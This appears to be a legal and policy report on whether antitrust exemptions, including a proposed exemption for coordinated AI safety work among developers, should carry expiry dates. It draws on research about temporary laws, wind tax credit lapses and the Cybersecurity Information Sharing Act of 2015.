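# Expiry dates for antitrust exemptions in fast-moving technology

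## How an antitrust exemption works and what an expiry date changes

Antitrust law, called competition law in most other countries, limits the agreements that rival firms may make. An antitrust exemption lifts or loosens that limit for conduct that lawmakers want to encourage, such as rivals warning each other of computer attacks or planning emergency production together. Some exemptions are permanent, while others have a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Renewal requires a new legal act, called a reauthorization. If the reauthorization comes late, the period between expiry and renewal is called a lapse.

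According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators in 2026 for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), and four consumers sued the leading developers over an alleged agreement to slow development. If Congress grants an exemption, it will have to decide whether to set an expiry date.

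### Which agreements the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade." Read literally, that would forbid an ordinary business partnership, since partners stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its overview of the antitrust laws. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a firm that holds back a product by its own decision does not violate it, even if its rivals then do the same.

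Judges apply one of two standards. They treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means that proof of the agreement is enough to establish a violation and no justification counts. This category includes price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets. Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds agreements to restrict output, which include promises among competitors to limit the development or supply of a product. Most other agreements, and most cases, come under the rule of reason, which requires the court to examine the purpose and effects of the arrangement and decide whether its benefits to competition outweigh its harms. A defendant can win such a case, though usually after a long and expensive factual inquiry.

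The line between per se illegality and the rule of reason is not fixed. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court described output limits among competitors as ordinarily illegal per se, but declined to apply that rule because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints. Firms that cooperate on safety might hope for similar treatment, but the Court rejected a safety defense in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that even under the rule of reason a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit, although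 he allows that judges could be more receptive when the risks are catastrophic.

### Who can sue, for how much and for how long

Several parties can enforce antitrust law in the United States. The Department of Justice can bring civil cases, and only it can bring criminal ones, which it mostly reserves for clear offenses such as price fixing. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, or more if the gains or losses were larger, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. The FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents or enforce their states' antitrust laws. Any person or business injured by a violation can also sue, and private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits.

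The Clayton Act of 1914 entitles a successful private plaintiff to three times the actual loss, known as triple or treble damages, plus court costs and attorneys' fees, according to FindLaw's *Antitrust Enforcement and The Consumer*. Each participant in an illegal agreement, however small, is liable for the full damages for the harm that all of them caused. Since Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials (1981), a firm that pays those damages cannot make the others contribute under federal law.

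Private parties, states and the federal government must sue for antitrust damages "within four years after the cause of action accrued," according to the code text published by govinfo. Under Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research (1971), that period generally starts when the defendant's act injures the plaintiff, and if an illegal agreement continues, each new injurious act starts a new period. Criminal prosecutors have a separate five-year limit, and the four-year limit does not apply to plaintiffs who seek only a court order to stop the conduct.

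A statute can protect an agreement from challenge by all possible plaintiffs, which a friendly administration cannot do. The Justice Department can announce in a letter that it has no present intention of challenging an agreement, but the letter does not bind a state attorney general or a class of customers, and the next administration may take a different view.

### What an exemption takes away

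Exemptions vary in strength. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides a full exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats for purposes the act allows. Such an exchange "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws." The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research ventures, is much weaker. It requires courts to judge ventures under the rule of reason rather than condemn them per se, and it can limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount, but a venture can still lose in court. It also excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes an exception to that exclusion for restrictions tied to a demonstrated risk, under a process that is "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable."

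An exemption's coverage matters as much as its strength. An exemption from federal law alone may still allow suits under state antitrust law, so drafters who want to block those suits have to name state law in the exemption. Conduct outside the exemption's definition isn't protected, so companies that use an information-sharing exemption to compare prices are still liable for price fixing.

A sunset clause doesn't change how the exemption works before the expiry date, but it changes what happens if Congress is too busy or divided to act. A permanent exemption stays in force unless its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it, whereas one with a sunset clause ends unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it.

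### One agreement at four moments

Suppose four AI developers sign a seven-year agreement on January 1, 2030. They promise to report dangerous test results to one another and to hold back any model for 90 days if it fails a shared test. A new federal exemption fully protects such agreements from that day until the end of 2032. Congress misses that deadline, renews the exemption on July 1, 2033, and lets it end for good on December 31, 2034. The developers hold back one model in March 2031, another in March 2033 and a third in March 2035. Each time, a business customer claims a loss of $10 million, which comes to $30 million when damages are tripled.

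Before it expires, the exemption defeats a claim over the 2031 delay. But the customer has until March 2035 to file, and by then the exemption will have expired twice. Whether it still works against a late suit depends on its wording. If the statute provides that the delay was no violation, the developers have the better case, because courts presume that changes in law do not attach new consequences to past acts, as the Supreme Court held in Landgraf v. USI Film Products (1994). If the statute merely forbids courts to hear such suits, the customer can argue that the bar ended on the expiry date. The general federal rule on expired temporary statutes preserves liabilities that arose under them but has no equivalent provision for protections. A savings clause fills this gap by keeping protection for conduct that took place before expiry. Grandfathering goes further by letting agreements made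 before expiry keep the old protection until they end. Grandfathering already matters in 2032, when a developer has to decide whether to pay its share of a testing laboratory that will take four years to repay the cost.

**During the lapse.** On January 1, 2033, the agreement returns to ordinary antitrust law but does not become illegal merely because the exemption expired. The exchange of test results would probably get the rule of reason, while the 90-day hold might be illegal per se. The March 2033 delay therefore exposes the developers to a $30 million claim, which the customer can bring until March 2037. A savings clause gives them little help because the delay came after expiry. They could argue that they made their only agreement in 2030, when it was lawful, and have merely carried it out. The customer would answer that they chose to keep to it after the exemption expired. Few general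 counsels would want their company to be the test case. Grandfathering would solve this problem for the four original signatories, but a fifth developer that joined in February 2033 would be unprotected. The original four might be too if they widened the agreement's terms.

A retroactive renewal also covers the time during which the law had lapsed. If Congress writes the July 2033 act this way, the claim over the March delay fails, even if the customer has already sued. Only a final judgment would survive, because Congress may not reopen one (Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm, 1995). A renewal that applied only from its enactment would leave a six-month gap in protection, with damages suits possible until mid-2037. A savings clause in the original act would not fill that gap, but grandfathering would fill it for the original agreement. If the developers stopped cooperating in January, neither kind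 of renewal can supply the warnings they did not send in February.

**After the final end.** The delay of March 2035 falls under ordinary law, and the customer has until March 2039 to sue. With a savings clause, the developers stay protected for what they did under the exemption. Without one, they could face damages claims over the protected years until the end of 2038. Grandfathering would also cover the 2035 delay and any others until the agreement ends in December 2036. Its drawback is that firms that see the end coming have an incentive to sign long agreements just before it. A twenty-year agreement signed in December 2034 would stay exempt until December 2054, unless the drafters capped the extra years.

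Without either clause, a cautious firm will make no commitment that runs past the expiry date. The exemption therefore supports commitments of up to three years on its first day but only six months halfway through its last year, even though the statute has not changed.

### Two rival claims

Defenders of sunset clauses argue that an expiry date forces the firms that benefit to justify the exemption again and gives legislators a regular occasion to correct it. They worry about capture, in which firms turn a rule to their own benefit at the public's expense. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one anonymous antitrust expert recalls a long history of industry groups that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warns that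 Congress might enact rules that technology soon makes obsolete, and prefers guidance from the agencies because they can withdraw it more easily. An exemption with an expiry date offers some of that flexibility and, unlike guidance, also binds private plaintiffs.

According to the insecurity claim, legislatures near a deadline either renew the exemption automatically, setting a new date without a review, or let a few legislators block renewal to win something unrelated. Meanwhile, firms avoid commitments that outlast the term. On this account, the public gets neither the scrutiny it was promised nor the long-term cooperation for which Congress granted the exemption.

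The two claims lead to different expectations about the record:

| Where to look | If the discipline claim is right | If the insecurity claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | Hearings, audits, and evidence from firms of how they used the exemption | No review; the extension travels inside a spending or defense bill |
| The text of the renewal | Narrower definitions, new conditions, repaired mistakes | Clean extensions, which change only the date, and stopgaps of weeks or months |
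| Exemptions that end | Those that had lost their purpose or that firms had abused | Useful ones too, because of quarrels over other matters |
| Firms as the date nears | Agreements that run past it, in the expectation that a good case will win renewal | Shorter contracts, exit clauses, postponed projects |
| Firms during a lapse | Cooperation much as before | Less sharing, and lawyers who advise a halt |
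| Permanent exemptions, for comparison | Congress reviews and amends them less often | Congress amends them about as often |

Some of these signs are weaker than they look. Congress may extend an exemption unchanged because a careful review found nothing to fix, so the text of a renewal proves little without the hearings behind it. Changes in firms' behavior are even harder to see, because companies rarely publish what they decided not to share or sign. That makes the 2025 lapse of the cybersecurity law, when the protection actually stopped, a valuable case. Evidence for one claim also does not always count against the other. Congress could improve an exemption at every renewal while firms, unsure each time of the outcome, kept refusing to sign agreements longer than the term.

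## What research on temporary laws has found

Most research on temporary laws deals with tax breaks, surveillance powers and state agencies, and very little deals with antitrust. It is still relevant to the two rival claims, because those laws come up for renewal before the same kinds of legislature and attract the same kinds of lobbying as antitrust exemptions. The theory is well developed, but empirical tests of it are patchy.

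### The case for deciding twice

The idea of giving laws an expiry date is older than antitrust law. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in the *Federalist Papers* because it would oblige legislators to debate the army in public and give its opponents regular chances to warn the public. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) developed this reasoning into a general account of what expiry dates do.

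A legislature that passes a temporary law must vote again to keep it, and by then it has at least as much information as it had at the first vote. The second vote is very useful if the first decision was probably wrong, but if that decision was probably right, voting again mostly adds work and gives opponents an easy chance to defeat the law. Gersen therefore favors temporary laws where uncertainty is high, especially for newly recognized risks, which the public tends to overestimate just after a shock. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that people also underreact to new risks, because they dismiss evidence that conflicts with their beliefs and resist accepting a sure loss now to prevent an uncertain harm later. If so, a legislature might just as easily pass an exemption that is too narrow as one that is too broad.

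Gersen's other argument about information fits antitrust exemptions better. Firms that lobby for a law usually know more about its effects than legislators do, and they have reason to hide what hurts their case. If they must seek renewal in three years, legislators can punish them for having misled Congress the first time. Venture capitalists use the same method when they fund a start-up in installments and can stop between them. Only the members of an exempt agreement know what they told each other in private, so an expiry date gives Congress a chance to question them about it when they need a renewal.

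Legislators may ignore the evidence a temporary law produces. Congress, for example, extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. The expiry date can also distort the evidence. Firms may rush to use a benefit before it ends, which makes it look more effective than a permanent law would be, or they may avoid costly changes that would be worth the cost only under a lasting law. Gersen points out that legislatures could then make the wrong decision about whether to extend a law. Congress could wrongly end an exemption for joint safety work, for instance. If developers decline to build a shared laboratory because the protection might expire, Congress will find little cooperation and may conclude that nobody needed the exemption.

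*Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), by the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, distinguishes ordinary sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply for a limited time, often to a limited group, and commit the legislature in advance to an evaluation. She argues that both can help law keep up with technology. She rejects the objection that they destroy legal certainty, because certainty has never meant that rules stay the same forever. A published expiry date is in one sense more predictable than a permanent statute that a majority could repeal next month. This defense is weaker for firms whose plans extend past the expiry date.

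Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, worry that an agency given broad powers by Congress may use them decades later on problems the original legislators never imagined, and for purposes the current Congress would not approve. Since Congress now passes few major laws, it does not correct this. Adler and Walker propose a return to regular reauthorization, backed where necessary by sunset clauses or by "hammer" provisions, which impose an unwelcome result if Congress does nothing. They accept that in some fields the drawbacks of mandatory reauthorization will outweigh the benefits. Pierce (2020), in a reply, shares their concern and extends it to old statutes that give broad powers to the president, such as the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The argument also applies to any antitrust exemption under which officials approve agreements among rivals. It applies less well to an automatic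 exemption, because there firms, rather than officials, put the exemption to new uses.

### What a second vote costs

Gersen concludes that a temporary law could take more or less total effort than a permanent one, contrary to the common objection that temporary laws waste effort because Congress has to pass them again. A permanent law requires one hard fight to enact and then some effort each year to defend it against repeal. A temporary law usually meets less resistance at the start, and opponents have little reason to attack it in its second year if it will expire in its third. But its supporters have to win a second enactment, which is much harder than blocking a repeal. For terms as short as three years, Gersen finds that the effort of enactment alone probably makes the temporary law more work overall. Temporary laws certainly shift some of the work from current legislators to their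 successors.

Temporary laws also impose costs on the people they govern. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, who studied a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, note that people may have to pay to switch twice, once when the rule takes effect and again when it ends. Another drawback they list is that the law may be of lower quality, because drafters may take less care over a text they expect to be short-lived.

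An expiry date makes an exemption less valuable to the firms it covers, especially if they think renewal is unlikely. Suppose an exemption is worth *v* a year to them, and they value each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. In Gersen's formula, a permanent exemption that is sure to survive is worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + …, or *v*/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the total is ten times the annual benefit. A three-year exemption with no prospect of renewal is worth only 2.7 times the annual benefit. If the firms expect Congress to renew it each time with a probability of 90 percent, it is worth about 7.9 times the annual benefit, and at 50 percent about 4.3 times.

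A credible prospect of renewal restores most of the value lost to an expiry date if the benefits arrive evenly, but they often don't. The founders of a joint laboratory with a four-year payback, for example, must risk their whole investment on the first renewal vote.

### Who holds the advantage at renewal

An expiry date shifts power within the legislature, because the majority that writes it decides what a future Congress will have to discuss. Gersen cites 1992 research in which expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs. In return, the chairs in office when a law expires get to rewrite its terms. Congress as a whole also gains power relative to the executive, because an agency that depends on renewal has reason to heed its wishes.

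The rule that returns if nothing passes may matter most at the deadline. Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, models the vote and finds that renewal depends on the permanent policy underneath, and on whether key legislative actors can accept it, rather than on the temporary policy itself. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a permanent exemption survives if 41 senators will defend it against repeal, while a temporary one may need 60 who prefer it to ordinary antitrust law. If nearly everyone finds ordinary antitrust law intolerable for the conduct in question, renewal is close to automatic and the firms have to prove little. If a sizable minority is content with ordinary law, the exemption can lapse even though it has worked well. The quality of the exemption affects renewal only so far as it changes how legislators rank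 it against ordinary law.

Kysar's main complaint is that legislators use this power to collect *rents*, the economists' term for the campaign contributions, votes and other benefits that interest groups supply in return for favorable laws. A permanent law might bring in rents once, Kysar argues, but a law that keeps expiring brings them in repeatedly. When an aide asked a member of Congress why the expiring tax breaks were not made permanent, the member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" A lobbyist told a tax journal in 1995 that after a one-year extension, "your client thinks you're a hero and they sign on for another year." Limits on campaign contributions strengthen legislators' motive to pass temporary laws, since a legislator who can't collect a large sum at once can collect smaller ones at each deadline.

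This evidence is anecdotal, and the theory behind it is open to a reasonable objection, since legislators can also extract support by threatening to repeal a permanent law. Gersen adds that interest groups should pay less for a short-lived benefit, so repeated payments need not add up to more. Kysar replies that a threat of repeal is weak, because repeal requires both houses and the president, whereas expiry requires only delay. Kysar seems right. Supporters of sunset clauses rely on the same asymmetry when they say that the beneficiaries should bear the burden of proof, so an expiry date that makes firms answer to Congress also makes them depend on it.

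Kysar also doubts that frequent contact produces candor. Interest groups that meet the same legislators at every deadline may capture them, particularly when a few firms benefit and the costs are spread over the public. Antitrust exemptions fit this pattern, and customers who pay slightly more or wait slightly longer for a product have little reason to attend a renewal hearing. Still, Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, not a ban. The presumption is strongest for tax provisions whose expiry dates serve only to make them look cheap, and weaker for emergency or experimental measures. A first exemption for an untried form of cooperation could count as experimental, at least until its second or third unchanged renewal.

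### Do expiry dates help bills pass?

Sponsors often add a sunset clause to win over doubters. Whether this works is hard to test, because sponsors may add one when a bill is in trouble, which would make a simple comparison of temporary and permanent bills misleading. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, addressed this problem using data from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). They used the number of children a legislator had as an instrument, meaning something that should affect whether the legislator includes a sunset clause but have no separate effect on whether the bill passes. They estimated that a sunset clause raises the chance of enactment by 60 percent on average across bills, and by about 20 percent among bills that already contained one.

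Both estimates are uncertain. The method fails if family size affects a bill's fate in some other way, for instance if legislators with large families are more likely to belong to one party or to sponsor different kinds of bills. The larger estimate is also hard to believe if it means 60 percentage points, the usual unit in models of this kind, because fewer than one in twenty bills introduced in that Congress became law. The effect's direction is plausible, but its size is doubtful. A clause that makes a bill easier to pass may also let a weak exemption through on the promise of a later review, even though nobody has yet arranged one.

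A randomized experiment makes even the direction of the effect less certain. In the fall of 2019, Underhill and Ayres (2022, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*) asked 1,639 American adults to rate proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients. They randomly varied whether a law had no sunset clause, a fixed expiry date, or an expiry that depended on an evaluation, and whether it leaned liberal, conservative or neither. Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Randomization makes the comparison more reliable, but the participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, and a senator who can trade a vote for something else may behave quite differently.

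Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Their share of all legislation rose from 3.49 percent in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, and most of the temporary laws in the study expired. This counts against the common belief that temporary laws become permanent. But their expiry does not show that anyone reviewed them, since a law written for a passing problem can lapse without debate. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, object to legislators using an expiry date merely to overcome opposition to a bill. The experiment above suggests that this tactic may also be unreliable.

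### Review by the states

American states ran the largest trial of compulsory review. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and about half the states soon adopted some version, according to Gersen. Under these laws, agencies would close on a set date unless the legislature voted to keep them. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Brian Baugus and Feler Bose, 2015) sorts the surviving laws by which agencies they cover. Some states review every agency on a schedule, some only licensing and regulatory boards, some a selected list, and some whichever bodies the legislature picks. Comparisons between states need to account for these differences, because a sunset law can mean a full audit every few years or only an occasional review of a single licensing board, such as the one for barbers.

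Most early assessments found sunset laws disappointing. Reviews took up agencies' and committees' time, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi observed in 1982 that only trivial regulations had disappeared, most of which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with softer performance audits.

A study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt (2025) found far more favorable effects. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that adopting sunset laws is associated with a rise in real output per person of about 27 percent, or $9,000, within ten years. The gains taper off after about five years, which Quandt attributes to the first reviews clearing a backlog of the weakest agencies while the rest learn how to survive. Only four states adopted sunsets for individual rules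 rather than agencies, and the evidence there is thinner, though the estimated gain in Tennessee is roughly $3,000 per person.

The data run from 1963 to 2022, according to *New Research* from the Cicero Institute, where Quandt is chief economist. Jones and Quandt compared changes in states that adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. They also estimated how each adopting state would have fared without the law by building a "synthetic" version of it, a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before adoption. Some of their estimates for agency reviews are as high as 60 percent.

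Effects this large should make a reader suspicious. A gain of 27 percent over a decade means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, so periodic review of state agencies would have to more than double the usual American rate. The late 1970s also brought an oil boom and heavy migration to the South and West, which could have raised growth in some adopting states regardless of the reviews. According to the summary, the average effect shrinks when the comparison leaves out poorly matched states, and some groups of adopters show small or negative effects. The 27 percent figure is harder to accept than the summary's practical advice, which is to require an affirmative vote, avoid automatic extensions, and measure outcomes before the review begins. Even so, a state agency is a poor stand-in for a group of competitors, because the agency must keep doing its job while it waits for the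 vote, whereas firms can stop cooperating.

### Surveillance powers and the missing information

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set many new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress debated them intensely, passed a short extension, and in March 2006 made most of them permanent. It then repeatedly extended the few that still had an expiry date, without substantive changes. Emily Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that such deadlines rarely produced the reassessment that was supposed to justify them. Part of the reason is that intelligence agencies held the information Congress needed to judge the powers, much of it secret, and that any legislator who let one lapse risked blame for the next attack.

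In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using one of the expiring powers to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. When that power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave critics leverage, but they had learned the facts from a leak, and earlier deadlines had passed without either reform or disclosure. Competitors who exchange confidential safety findings would similarly know more about what they did than the legislators who review them. An exemption could reduce this advantage by requiring the firms to file records of their conduct. The surveillance statutes could not easily require such records in public.

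### Wind farms and research laboratories

None of these studies measures what firms do as an expiry date approaches. The best evidence on that comes from tax credits, particularly the federal production tax credit for wind power. Since 1992 it has paid wind farms a fixed amount per unit of electricity for their first ten years, but for most of its history a project had to be running before a set date to qualify. Congress repeatedly let that date arrive before it acted. The figures below show newly installed capacity in megawatts, rounded from the Department of Energy's annual reports on the wind market.

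| Year | New wind capacity | Status of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,700 | In force, due to expire on December 31 |
| 2002 | 400 | Lapsed until March |
| 2003 | 1,700 | In force, due to expire on December 31 |
| 2004 | 400 | Lapsed until October |
| 2005 | 2,400 | In force, renewed before the deadline |
| 2006 | 2,500 | In force, renewed before the deadline |
| 2007 | 5,200 | In force |
| 2011 | 6,800 | In force |
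| 2012 | 13,100 | In force, due to expire on December 31 |
| 2013 | 1,100 | Renewed on January 2, with a new test for eligibility |
| 2014 | 4,900 | Lapsed until December, but projects begun earlier still qualified |
| 2015 | 8,600 | Lapsed until December, but projects begun earlier still qualified |

Installations fell by about three quarters in 2002 and 2004 and by more than 90 percent in 2013, even though the credit had lapsed for barely two days before the 2013 fall. During 2012, developers could not know whether a project finished in 2013 would earn anything, so they hurried to complete the projects they had and started few others. Renewing the credit retroactively could not restore projects that nobody had started. Merrill Jones Barradale (2010), in *Impact of Public Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, traces part of the cycle to bargaining between developers and electric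 utilities, who put off signing long-term power contracts until they know whether the credit will exist.

The yearly falls overstate the damage, though, because much of the 2012 boom consisted of projects that would otherwise have opened in 2013. The two years averaged 7,100 megawatts, slightly above 2011. The earlier cycles look worse, with an average of about 1,050 megawatts a year from 2001 to 2004 and more than twice that in 2005 and 2006, when Congress renewed on time. But timely renewal wasn't the only cause of that growth, since turbines were improving, natural gas was getting more expensive and several states had begun to require renewable power.

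Under a new eligibility test introduced in 2013, a project qualified if construction had begun before the deadline, even if it opened later. The credit then lapsed for most of 2014 and again for most of 2015, but the industry kept building. The test is close to grandfathering, and the continued building suggests that protecting commitments already made can matter more to investors than keeping the statute continuously in force. The comparison is suggestive at best, because other conditions changed over the same years.

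Congress created the federal credit for research spending in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times, often after it had lapsed, and made it permanent only in December 2015. It never restored the credit for one twelve-month gap, from July 1995 to June 1996. Business spending on research kept rising through that gap, with no collapse like the one in wind. The credit covered a small share of the cost of research, and companies do not dismiss a laboratory's staff over a benefit they expect to get back. Kysar notes that late renewals still led firms to keep extra records in the hope of a retroactive extension and threatened some financing arrangements. General Electric warned investors in 2007 that another tax provision was due to expire, although Congress had already extended it four times.

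The contrast suggests that an uncertain renewal does more harm when more of a project's value depends on the law. At the time, the law often determined whether a wind project made a profit or a loss. Joint safety work among AI developers could resemble either case. Routine warnings about dangerous test results take few resources, and many would probably continue under ordinary antitrust law. A binding promise to delay a product seems closer to the wind case, because it could be illegal per se without the exemption.

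A tax credit also differs from a liability shield in other ways that make it an imperfect guide. A company can calculate exactly what it would lose if a credit expired, but losing a shield exposes it to a lawsuit that may never come and could end in triple damages. Cautious lawyers may respond to that small chance of a very large loss more strongly than the average cost would justify. A completed wind farm also kept its credit for ten years whatever Congress did next, while an exemption without grandfathering ends for old and new agreements alike. The wind figures may therefore understate the problem for an exemption. They also overstate it in some respects, because firms have their own reasons to share safety information and can redesign an agreement so that it would survive under the rule of reason. A developer with a half-finished turbine has no such option.

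Tax provisions and antitrust exemptions also get expiry dates for different reasons. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that legislators use them in tax law to get around budget limits, since a break that officially ends in two years appears to cost far less than a permanent one. Kysar counts fifteen tax provisions due to expire in 1991 and 1992 together, and sixty-nine in 2010 alone. By 2014, according to *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014), there were more than fifty that Congress had neither made permanent nor repealed. An antitrust exemption costs the Treasury little or nothing, so legislators don't need an expiry date to make it look less expensive. Congress would therefore have less reason to renew it a year at a time, but it also would not renew the exemption through the annual tax package it used for the credits.

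### The advice of two antitrust commissions

Two national commissions have considered antitrust exemptions as a class. The first, President Carter's National Commission for the Review of Antitrust Laws and Procedures, reported in January 1979. It wanted competition to remain the general rule for the economy, with exceptions requiring either compelling evidence that competition cannot work in the field or a clearly more important social purpose. It said the government should still choose the means that harm competition least when granting an exception. An expiry date fits this test, because an exemption that lasts longer than its purpose requires restricts competition more than necessary.

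The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created in 2002, recommended in its 2007 report that Congress grant exemptions rarely, and only for as long as someone can make a clear case that the conduct would otherwise risk antitrust liability and is necessary for a goal that outweighs the benefits of a free market. It advised Congress to consider limited exemptions, such as those that replace triple damages with actual damages, and to include a sunset clause so that each exemption ends unless Congress renews it. Its reasoning resembled Kysar's account of interest groups, but it drew the opposite conclusion. Because the beneficiaries of an exemption will always be better organized than consumers, the commission reasoned, the law should at least require them to return and argue for renewal.

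Besides an expiry date, the commission recommended that the FTC, in consultation with the Justice Department, report to Congress before any vote on renewal. The report would cover whether the conduct still needs protection and how the exemption has affected competition. This addresses the weakness that the surveillance powers exposed, because a body other than the beneficiaries would gather the facts. It would work only if the FTC could see what the firms had done under the exemption, and if Congress read the report before the deadline forced it to decide. The commission based its advice on hearings, public comments and its members' judgment. It had no statistical comparison of temporary and permanent exemptions, and nobody has produced a convincing one since.

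### Why a decisive study is hard to design

Comparing temporary exemptions with permanent ones is a weak test of whether expiry dates lead to more frequent review by Congress or more useful cooperation. Congress tends to attach expiry dates to novel or disputed laws and to leave settled ones permanent. Temporary exemptions might therefore be amended more often simply because they are more controversial, and might attract fewer long agreements because they cover riskier activities. Only a few dozen federal exemptions exist, too few to adjust statistically for more than a few of these differences.

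Comparing the same firms over time avoids part of the problem. If they cooperate less in the months before a deadline and more again after a renewal, the deadline is more likely to be the cause than the nature of the law. The wind figures allow this comparison because turbines are easy to count. To do the same for an antitrust exemption, a researcher would need monthly records of the warnings firms exchanged or the joint projects they signed, collected the same way before, during and after a lapse.

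## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protections, including an antitrust exemption, to companies that warn each other or the federal government about attacks on computer systems. Congress wrote the whole act to last just under ten years, failed to renew it by September 30, 2025, and has since extended it only for months at a time. Many people call the law CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. That agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and runs the government's own sharing program.

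### What the act protects

Attackers who break into one bank often try the same method on the next, so the first bank's knowledge of the attack is useful to its rivals. Before 2015, the bank's lawyers had several reasons to worry about sharing a warning. It might contain customers' personal data, a journalist might obtain a copy sent to the government through a records request, and a private exchange between competitors might raise antitrust concerns. Congress passed the act after hearing from companies and others about the need for legal protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

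The act covers two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* describes or identifies a threat, such as the internet address of a malicious server or the trick attackers used on employees. A *defensive measure* detects, blocks or limits a threat, such as a filter that rejects messages from that server. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* allows but does not require a company to share either kind with any other company or the government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law." The company must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Companies that receive the information must keep it secure and respect any lawful limits the sender placed on its use.

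Three protections support this permission, and each deals with a different risk.

The antitrust exemption applies when two or more private entities exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures. It also covers help with preventing, investigating or limiting a threat, so one bank can lend its engineers to another during an attack. A separate section withholds protection from price fixing, market division and boycotts, and from exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans. Rivals may therefore warn each other that a supplier's software is unsafe, but the exemption does not cover an agreement to stop buying it. The act defines antitrust law to include state antitrust law that is consistent with federal antitrust law.

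The liability shield bars other lawsuits over monitoring a computer system or sharing indicators in the way the act prescribes. Without it, a customer might sue a company for disclosing personal data or intercepting messages, for example. A company that shares with the federal government generally gets this shield only if it uses the channel DHS operates. If it sends the same indicator directly to the Federal Bureau of Investigation, it can lose the liability shield but keep the disclosure exemption.

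The disclosure exemption keeps information that companies give the government from being released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents, or under similar state laws. Related provisions stop agencies from using the information to regulate the company that supplied it, and preserve the company's trade secrets and legal privileges. These protections matter little when two companies exchange warnings without involving the government, because the exchange creates no public record.

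Each risk returns when the act lapses, but ordinary law already provides part of the protection.

| Protection | Risk it removes | What remains during a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Public or private antitrust suits over an exchange between rivals | The rule of reason, and a 2014 statement by the federal antitrust agencies that such sharing is unlikely to break the law |
| Liability shield | Other suits over monitoring and sharing, such as privacy claims | Exceptions in the privacy statutes, and contracts among the members of a sharing group |
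| Disclosure exemption | Public release of what a company told the government | The general exemption for confidential business information, and a 2002 law on data about critical infrastructure |

These substitutes take more work to use. When the act lapses, a company's lawyers have to check several statutes instead of one and judge how a court would apply each to the message in question. During an attack, they may have only hours to do so.

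### The expiry clause

Section 1510 of title 6 sets when the act expires. In the original text on govinfo, its first subsection makes the act effective for a period "beginning on December 18, 2015 and ending on September 30, 2025." This period applies to the whole act, so the permission to share, the three protections and the duty of government inspectors to report on the program all end on the same date.

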